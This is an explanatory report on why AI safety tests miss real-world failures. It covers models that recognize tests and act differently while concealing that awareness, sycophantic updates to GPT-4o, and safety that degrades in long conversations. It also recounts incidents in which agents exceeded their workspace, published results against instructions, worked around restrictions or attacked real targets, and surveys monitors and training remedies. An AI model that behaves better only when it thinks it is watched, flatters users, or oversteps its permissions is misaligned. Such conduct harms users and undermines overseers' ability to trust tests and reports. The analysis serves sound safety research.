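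Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 10% of cases otherwise. If it recognizes 99% of tests, developers will measure a rate of

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.5%

The test underestimates the rate of misbehavior in real use almost fiftyfold, and adding more cases would not correct this. Training that penalizes misbehavior only in recognizable tests could widen the gap, because it might lower the rate in tests without changing the rate in real use.

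Current models can easily recognize a typical test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labeled 98.9–100% of the runs from conventional tests, often because of obvious signs like exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It mistook 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests, and many of those came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that the share of simulated deployments labeled as tests was almost the same, at 5.1%.

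These figures measure what a model can recognize when asked. The team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning to see how often it raised the possibility of being tested without being asked. The model explicitly considered that possibility, specifically for its alignment, in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 62–76% of the test runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

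A model can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, on Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

### From recognition to behavior

A model's ability to recognize a test affects the results only if the model behaves differently because of it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent doing a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what would be expected if they had been putting on good behavior for the tests.

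Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the test prompt told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's correct purpose raised scores substantially, and stating a wrong purpose lowered them. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the purpose wrongly most often. An agent that believes a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. The experiment shows that such beliefs can change test results, but it does not prove that they caused the original gap, because Hsu and Arnesen changed only the tests.

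An experiment with newer models gave a different result. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported adding one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that the task was a test, so it may have worked in the same way as Hsu and Arnesen's statements of purpose.

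This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative, but they fit a wider pattern in the same post. Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, and peralice judged that outside the obvious traps, Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer who looked only at the traps would have overestimated the improvement.

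To detect test awareness, Anthropic has an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity review each audit conversation, and a judge then decides whether that awareness influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the judge found such influence in 43% of conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is or, as Hsu and Arnesen's results might suggest, less safe.

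A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so confusion about the setting does not fully explain its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misbehavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

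### Rare failures, new tools and private data

Replaying real traffic avoids most of the signs that let a model recognize a test, but it cannot find failures that the sampled traffic doesn't trigger. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, yet it would happen about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the company still uses adversarial tests for such cases. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rates, though they have not yet tried this.

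Past conversations also cannot show how people will use a tool that did not exist at the time. If a new model can make payments and the old one could not, no prefix will contain a request that depends on a payment the model has already made. The study's forecasts covered successive models in one series, so they provide little evidence that such forecasts would be accurate after a larger change of this kind.

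The method also depends on graders recognizing misbehavior. Several kinds, such as stating something the model believes to be false, are hard to identify without reading the model's reasoning. If future models reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions, the forecast and the check after release could both underestimate how often models misbehave, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because OpenAI publishes neither the conversations nor the full reasoning.

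## Reports of failures in deployed systems

When a failure gets past a developer's tests, outsiders usually learn of it from users, journalists or the developer itself. In four cases between 2023 and 2026, the developer (Microsoft or OpenAI) published its own explanation of the failure.

### Bing chat, February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. Within days, users were posting hostile and erratic replies from it. *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (The Decoder, 2023) includes several of them. In one, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, had a virus. In others, it demanded an apology or asked the user not to leave. During a long conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him.

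Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, that Bing could become repetitive or stray from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company suggested that very long sessions confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes takes on the tone of the user's messages. That week, 71% of users' ratings of the AI's answers were positive, but an average like that mostly reflects ordinary searches and can stay high while a few long conversations go badly.

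The episode shows a gap between testing and use. In Roose's column, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that the vast majority of conversations in testing were shorter and more focused than Roose's. He also said that such behavior "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That claim is hard to accept, because a tester can type 15 questions as easily as a user can. Microsoft's statement that it had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for "social entertainment" is more plausible. Long conversations were uncommon even after release. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) cites a spokesperson who said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

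Microsoft's explanation does not cover how the model learned to hold conversations, so it is unclear whether a gap in training also contributed. Scott said he did not know why the model had answered Roose as it did. A model that continues text in the style of its prefix tends to answer hostility with hostility, however long its training conversations were. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, Microsoft also said that the model sometimes confused the user's words, the search results and its own answers, and Microsoft introduced tags to keep them apart. This flaw in how the software presented the conversation to the model could cause trouble in short sessions too. The content of the prefix may matter as much as its length. Willison's timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* includes a news report that the chatbot went wrong when a user gave it an article about itself.

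Microsoft's first remedy, announced in a second *The new Bing & Edge* post, was to limit each user to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the program cleared the conversation from the model's context. A turn cap keeps conversations to lengths at which the model behaves well, without changing the model itself. It cannot prevent a bad reply in the first five turns, and it rules out tasks that need a long discussion. Microsoft thought the loss was small because the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

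Microsoft soon relaxed the cap, allowing ten turns per session by March 8, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Ten is still below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had reported trouble, so the higher cap is no evidence that long sessions had become safe. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the cap itself achieved, because Microsoft reportedly made other changes. *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports that Microsoft rewrote the system prompt to tell the model to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss sentience. Microsoft said in a later update that it had separately changed behavior that made replies seem "defensive or adversarial".

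### A flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version of the model on April 28.

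In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Within days, it published a longer account, explaining that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

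A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w in the total, the rewards are

honest = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

At w = 0.2, honesty scores 0.74 and flattery 0.58. The order changes at a weight of about 0.43, and at w = 0.5 flattery scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Above the crossover, training makes flattery more probable on the same kind of message the model receives in use. This part of the failure comes from a bad reward.

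The other part is a gap in evaluation. OpenAI's offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one, and users liked the new version. Unlike Microsoft's testing of Bing, the A/B test had realistic inputs because they came from people using the actual product. But it measured success by ratings, preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please its raters would do well on these measures, so longer or more varied conversations would not have exposed the problem without a different measure.

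Some expert testers had warned that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It also wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, and their account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is less favorable to the company. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return daily, which was by then an important measure of success. Both accounts could be true if the team's concerns never entered the formal test results, but the newspaper's account puts more of the blame on the decision to release the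 model and less on a missing test.

The April changes also cannot explain all of ChatGPT's flattery. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. OpenAI also said it had seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

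On August 26, 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The same day, a family sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

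The model's weights stay the same during a conversation, and only the prefix grows. By "degrade", OpenAI therefore means that a trained response carries over imperfectly from short prefixes to long ones. This is the gap between single replies and conversations, and of the four explanations it comes closest to a mismatch in training. But OpenAI does not say how many long conversations its safety training contained, so the cause remains an inference.

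The same post gives a second cause, which it does not link to length. A classifier, a separate program meant to block harmful replies, sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were. The training reward may also have contributed, because the overly flattering GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until that month. People who have very long conversations may also differ from other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. If distress leads people to talk for longer, failures will be concentrated in long conversations even if length has no effect on the model. Controlled studies avoid this problem by testing every model with the same simulated user.

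By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks and was sending sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new test of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail them. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped test GPT-5 that month, told The New York Times that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The two groups may have tested different versions of GPT-5, since OpenAI updated it in October, and they may also have tested different skills. One of OpenAI's evaluations used explicit requests for dangerous instructions, which are easier to recognize than a risk that builds up through small hints.

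In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries to address risks that emerge gradually or across separate chats (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). In rare, high-risk situations, a model trained for the purpose writes a short factual note about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can then consider the note in a later conversation, where a request might otherwise look harmless. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them to personalize ordinary chats. It also updated ChatGPT's training to make better use of warning signs. The table gives the reported improvement in how often the model responded safely in difficult internal tests.

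| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before or after the change, so these gains are hard to interpret. If 50% is a relative increase, safe responses might have risen from 40% to 60%, which would cut unsafe ones by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three-quarters. The figures also don't separate the effect of the notes from that of the new training.

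The gains across conversations are weak evidence about whether safety training degrades. In a new chat, the model may have no access to the user's earlier ones, and training cannot help it respond to a warning it cannot see. The 50% gain within one conversation is more relevant because the warning signs were already in the conversation and the model had been making poor use of them.

A turn cap removes the model's own misleading replies from the context, but it also removes any sign that the user is in danger. A safety summary preserves that sign but can also preserve a mistake, much as Qwen3-8B kept counting from the wrong number that Serval had planted. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false summary could make ChatGPT needlessly wary of an ordinary request, though OpenAI found no meaningful difference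 in users' preferences when it tested the summaries in everyday chats.

### A long-running model at OpenAI, July 2026

The fourth case involves an agent that OpenAI had not released to the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, the same one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model sometimes acted outside its workspace or sought information it was not supposed to have. In one instance it published results outside the company, although its user had told it to share them only internally. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused access.

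OpenAI attributes the failures to the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. A model that works for hours or days has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a test designed for shorter tasks may end before the unwanted behavior appears. Controls that check one action at a time can also miss a harmful sequence, such as the split transfer in Yu, Carroll and Bentley's simulated bank.

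OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and found that improving the model on them also made it behave more safely in real use. It added a monitor that checks the whole run so far and can pause it until the user reviews it. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity, but it gives no counts, and the model may not have attempted the same thing in each replay. OpenAI has since restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

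This is the clearest of the four examples of a gap between tests and use, because the old tests missed the behavior and tests drawn from real incidents helped correct it. There is also some evidence of a gap in training, because OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long rollouts, and that the model stayed aligned for longer after being trained in this skill. This comes closer to an experiment than anything in the other three reports, since OpenAI changed the training and saw the behavior change. But OpenAI does not say how long the rollouts were, how it measured the improvement or whether it changed anything else at the same time.

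When a model loses track of a restriction after many hours of work, the failure is arguably a lack of ability, even if it looks like disobedience. Forgetting can't explain every incident, though, because in one of them the model wrote openly that it was working around a restriction. The publication of results was partly innocent, because the task's public instructions told participants to post their results. The model had received conflicting instructions and followed the wrong ones.

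The reward could also be a cause, since training that rewards only solving hard problems will favor a model that does not give up. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on a company that hosts AI models. It calls reward hacking a common problem in training and warns that persistence "can amplify misalignment". Finally, earlier models may have had the same tendency without the skill to act on it. If so, longer tests of those models would not have revealed it.

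### Frequency, cause and who tells the story

An incident report can establish that a failure occurs in real use and that the developer's checks missed it, but not how often it occurs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, which then had 800 million weekly users. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because reporters hear about only some cases and some of these people might have had a crisis without a chatbot.

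Rare events are hard to count even when a developer can search its own traffic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector found all of these and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages, then in a million messages it would flag 500 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. A small change in the detector can therefore change the estimate greatly. Deployment simulation has the same difficulty with rare misbehavior.

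Reports are also weak evidence about causes, partly because a responsible company fixes a problem without waiting for a controlled experiment. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it reversed all the changes at once. This was the right thing to do for users, and the resulting improvement confirmed that something in the update was to blame, but it could not show which change.

The developer also has an interest in how people understand the cause. If the failure is blamed on very long or unusual conversations, it sounds rare and a technical fix sounds sufficient. If it happened because the company rewarded approval and tracked how many people came back each day, it raises questions about the company's business. Admissions that could harm a company therefore deserve more weight than its claims of improvement. OpenAI made such admissions when it said that it was wrong to release the GPT-4o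 update and that safety training may degrade.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. OpenAI still investigates the cases and writes the explanations itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Redwood Research (2026) carried out a brief outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the attack, not the part of training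 that might have produced this behavior.

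## Experiments that train models on their own outputs

An incident report rarely shows whether different training would have prevented the failure, but researchers can test this by changing the training and checking whether the behavior changes. In many of these experiments, the learner acts and is then taught the right response in the situations it reaches.

### The DAgger loop

The classic version is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues designed for programs that imitate an expert. It has six steps:

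1. Record the expert doing the task, with the expert's action in each situation.
2. Train a learner to predict those actions.
3. Let the learner do the task and record every situation it gets into.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
5. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new learner on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep the learner that performs best on a validation test.

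In step 4, the expert only supplies labels. If the learner has steered onto the grass, the recording continues from there, and the expert marks how to steer back. The expert can take the controls for part of step 3, because an untrained learner makes mistakes that a better one would not. Ross and colleagues found that the loop often worked best when the expert did this only in the first round.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested its method, DAgger, on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. A planning program can label any number of situations with little effort. No equivalent program exists for text, so someone has to decide how each flawed draft should continue.

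### Why scheduled sampling differs

Scheduled sampling, introduced by Bengio and colleagues, needs no expert because it reuses the reference text. At each position, the model receives the real previous word with probability ε, and otherwise a word it chose itself. Training starts with ε near 1 and gradually lowers it. The target is always the next word of the reference, even when the model's own word makes that target wrong. A DAgger expert would read the altered text and could choose a different target.

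Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this procedure aims at the wrong distribution. Suppose a dataset contains only two phrases, "happy birthday" and "bon voyage", equally often. The model has learned to start with each first word half the time. When the program replaces the real first word with the model's choice, that choice has nothing to do with which phrase the program drew from the data. After the model's own "bon", the target is therefore "voyage" half the time and "birthday" half the time. Counting also the cases where the program keeps the real word, the best prediction under this training is

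P(voyage | bon) = ε + (1 − ε) × ½ = (1 + ε) / 2

The second word should match the first with probability 1. At ε = 0.5 the probability is 0.75, so a quarter of the model's phrases would be "bon birthday" or "happy voyage". At ε = 0 the model ignores the first word. More data would not help, because the training targets are wrong. Huszár notes that a model that ignores its prefix may recover better from mistakes, but only by giving up the information in the prefix.

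Scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score for image captions from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues won a 2015 captioning contest with it. When they trained with the model's own words throughout, the score fell to 11.2. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning the task that way, but it also follows from Huszár's argument. Huszár suspects that the successful version worked because training stopped before the model reached the wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues also tried replacing words at random instead of with the model's choices, and the score was 29.2. Random noise therefore accounted for some of the benefit, which supports Schmidt's view that these remedies work partly as regularization.

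### Changing only the histories

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* describes a cleaner test, on a program that collects passages one at a time to answer questions that need two to four of them. After a wrong pick, the right next step is still to find a missing passage, so the training program can correctly label the next step after any series of picks without a human or larger model.

The researchers trained one retriever only on histories of correct picks. They trained a second retriever with half of these replaced by histories it had produced itself, and collected new ones in every pass through the data. Both retrievers had the same model design, loss and number of training examples.

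On questions that needed four passages, 70% of the first retriever's histories contained a wrong passage by the third step. The retriever found a missing passage 67% of the time after a clean history and 28% of the time after a flawed one. Most of that difference arose because flawed histories were more common on harder questions. Deleting the wrong passages from the flawed histories, which isolates the effect of the mistakes themselves, raised the success rate by only 11 percentage points.

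As exposure bias predicts, the second retriever did about as well as the first after clean histories and recovered far more often after mistakes. Inserting artificial wrong passages into correct histories produced about half of the gain, and the rest depended on collecting new histories as the retriever changed. Another retriever, mentioned earlier, gained nothing from training on its own picks, but flaws in its history rarely affected its next choice.

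### The student writes and the teacher scores

For general text, a larger model can play the expert. This is on-policy distillation, the method Meta used for Muse Glimmer. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced it for language models. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on its own text by minimizing

loss = E over y ~ p_S of [ (1/T) Σₜ D( p_T(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), p_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

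Here x is the prompt, y is a reply of T tokens, p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and D measures how far apart those probabilities are. Older forms of distillation take y from the teacher or from a reference text. The simplest form trains the student only on the tokens the teacher wrote, without the teacher's probabilities for other tokens.

A common choice for D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p_S / p_T) over the student's own choices. In the harbor notice from earlier, the student gave "arrives" a probability of 0.5 and "leaves" 0.3. Suppose the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. If the student writes "arrives", the log-ratio is log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3, and training makes that word less probable. If it writes "leaves", the log-ratio is about −1.1, and training makes that word more probable. The teacher still scores the rest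 of the translation after "arrives", so the student is also trained on continuing from a wrong verb.

Agarwal and colleagues used students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. Their method improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. All the students had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, because a teacher's feedback is of little use when a student's output is incoherent.

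*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) reports that by 2026 the method was used in training large models, including MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2. The student may not need to keep writing new text during training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that a stored set of student replies often works as well as new ones or better, especially when teacher and student are poorly matched. This differs from the retrieval result, perhaps because a list of correct passages gives equally good labels after any history, while a teacher model may not.

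### Teachers and students taking turns

A further difficulty with agents is that a weak student may ruin a long task in its first few steps, after which the teacher can only give feedback on a run that has already failed. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, therefore let both models act in the same run. Before each turn, they choose at random whether to carry out the student's action or the teacher's, and they choose the teacher's less often as training goes on. The teacher labels every turn, whichever model acted.

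The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The table gives the share of tasks they solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. Li and colleagues could run 466 of its 500 tasks.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
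| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing beat the strongest alternative by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. On 466 tasks, a 3.9-point gain means about 18 more bugs fixed. Two independent samples of that size could differ by this much by chance, but both students improved, and both also did slightly better on a second set of tasks. The low score for reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the method, because those runs used a much smaller set of training tasks.

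Copying the teacher accounts for 11.7 points of the 4B student's 16.1-point improvement, but copying had a limit that fits covariate shift. Li and colleagues measured how far the student's predictions were from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With copying, this distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) separated two things that "on-policy" usually combines: which model produced the earlier steps of a run, and which model writes the current action. The teacher was the same model as the student but was given written advice about the task, so the two did not differ in size or original training. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed four kinds of agent task after each kind of training.

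| Earlier steps | Current action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

The best combination is usually the one closest to DAgger, in which the teacher demonstrates the next action after the student's own actions, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that fully on-policy training performed worst for all three models in their study. One reason was that the teacher had trouble completing actions that the student had half written. Its continuations were appropriate 56% of the time, compared with 80% when it wrote the whole action. A modest amount of fully on-policy training still helped when mixed with the other kinds.

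Trained Qwen3-14B students were also restarted in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong. Students trained on the student's earlier steps and the teacher's actions recovered most often. Those trained on teacher-made histories recovered about as rarely as the fully on-policy students. They did better than the on-policy students on tasks started from scratch, so an ordinary test score would not have revealed this weakness.

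### Teachers in unfamiliar territory

*Backtracking When It Strays* uses the term "reversed exposure bias" for the teacher's difficulty in judging text unlike its own, which may turn its guidance into noise. The paper shows that the teacher consistently gives the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does. This is weak evidence on its own, because a good teacher should also give mistakes a low probability. The teacher's predictions also drift increasingly over long passages, which is better evidence, although some of that drift could be a correct response to the different text.

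The paper's method allows small departures. When the student strays too far, the program returns to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there. It then appends this correction to the student's flawed text, so the student trains on a mistake followed by its repair. Scores on reasoning tasks rose by about 3% on average. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, warn that the problem can grow during training, because each updated student generates the text for the next round. They sample the training text from a mix of the student's and teacher's probabilities.

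These remedies assume that the teacher performs poorly in situations created by the student's mistakes. Zhao and Yu tested this in October 2026 by having the teacher take over partway through an untrained student's runs. They chose the points from the fifth turn on where the two models disagreed most, and had the teacher take over eight times from each. In ALFWorld's household tasks, 44.2% of takeovers succeeded, compared with 39.9% of the student's own runs from the same points. The teacher's and student's success rates were 10.2% and 6.1% for online shopping, and 27.5% and 18.6% for science experiments.

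Yet students trained on this teacher's scores kept running out of turns. Zhao and Yu attribute this to the token scores, which don't reflect whether a run later ends unfinished. The teacher gives a fair probability to one more look in a cupboard because that step is reasonable by itself. When the researchers showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers, its probabilities for the student's hedging and searching words fell two to three times as much as those for the rest of the student's thinking.

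Zhao and Yu call the compounding-error explanation "incomplete", which is fair if it refers to the teacher. Their experiment does not test whether the student's early mistakes lead it to make more. When the teacher took over, it succeeded only slightly more often than the student, but it completed 63% of ALFWorld tasks when it started from the beginning. Those were different tasks, and the way the takeover points were selected made them hard, but early mistakes could still have done considerable damage.

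The wasted turns, by contrast, come from the training signal and not from a gap between training and use, because the student trained on the kind of histories it meets in use. The student may have learned to waste turns from its teacher. Acting alone, the teacher ran out of turns in 40% of one set of ALFWorld tasks, and the student it trained ran out in 34%.

Zhao and Yu repair the teacher by picking the shortest successful takeover from each point, with a vote or another model as judge, and training the teacher to score as if it had seen that ending. Students of the repaired teacher beat the best competing method by an average of 12.8 points across twelve combinations of models and tasks. In the pairing Zhao and Yu examined closely, the student ran out of turns about half as often as with the original teacher. Choosing short, successful endings adds information about outcomes that the token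 scores lacked.

### Practice at correcting answers

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for correcting its own answers, without a teacher. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model answers a question and then tries again without being told whether its first answer was right. After training, the second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the first on a mathematics test. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The larger change was that it replaced only 1.4% of its right answers with wrong ones, down from 15.8%.

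The paper also reports supervised training on pairs of wrong and corrected answers. This worked nearly as well when the test supplied the faulty programs, but it made the model worse at correcting programs it had written itself. A developer who tested only with supplied errors would have missed the failure. The two methods differ in their training signal as well as in whose mistakes they use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the histories as the retrieval study does. The same qualification applies to the reasoning models that showed no self-conditioning.

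### Turning back after a bad opening

Nearly all these experiments measure ability, such as how many bugs a model fixes or how many passages it finds. A model that recovers from a wrong edit is not necessarily more honest or more careful with other people's data. Refusal training provides the most direct link to safety.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its token probabilities differed most from those of the same model before safety training over the first few tokens, and much less after that. Even before safety training, the model could continue a refusal. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful replies from 69% to 2%.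 Safety training could therefore make the model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase.

If a reply starts badly, the model must continue from a situation that its safety training hardly covered. Qi and colleagues trace this to both stages of training. People who write example replies don't write ones that start by helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening to learn from. If it refuses immediately 99.9% of the time, only about ten of 10,000 training replies to harmful requests would give it practice at recovering. On-policy training covers what the model does during training, which can leave out rare situations that matter in use.

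To fix this, they added recovery examples, which start with part of a harmful answer and then change to a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training deeper into the reply and often made models harder to misuse. The examples changed the prefixes but kept the desired behavior the same, so this is fairly good evidence that the models had been unsafe because their training lacked such prefixes. However, the examples also added more safety training, so a strict control would add the same number of ordinary refusals instead.

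Written recovery examples have the weakness of any off-policy data, because they show mistakes that someone imagined rather than the model's own. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects mistakes that a reasoning model makes itself. A separate guard model checks the reasoning as it appears and flags the point where it turns unsafe. The program stores the text up to that point and later has the model continue from it. Training rewards the model for ending with a safe answer, which for a harmless request must also not be a refusal. New mistakes replace the oldest ones in storage, so the training data stays current as the model changes.

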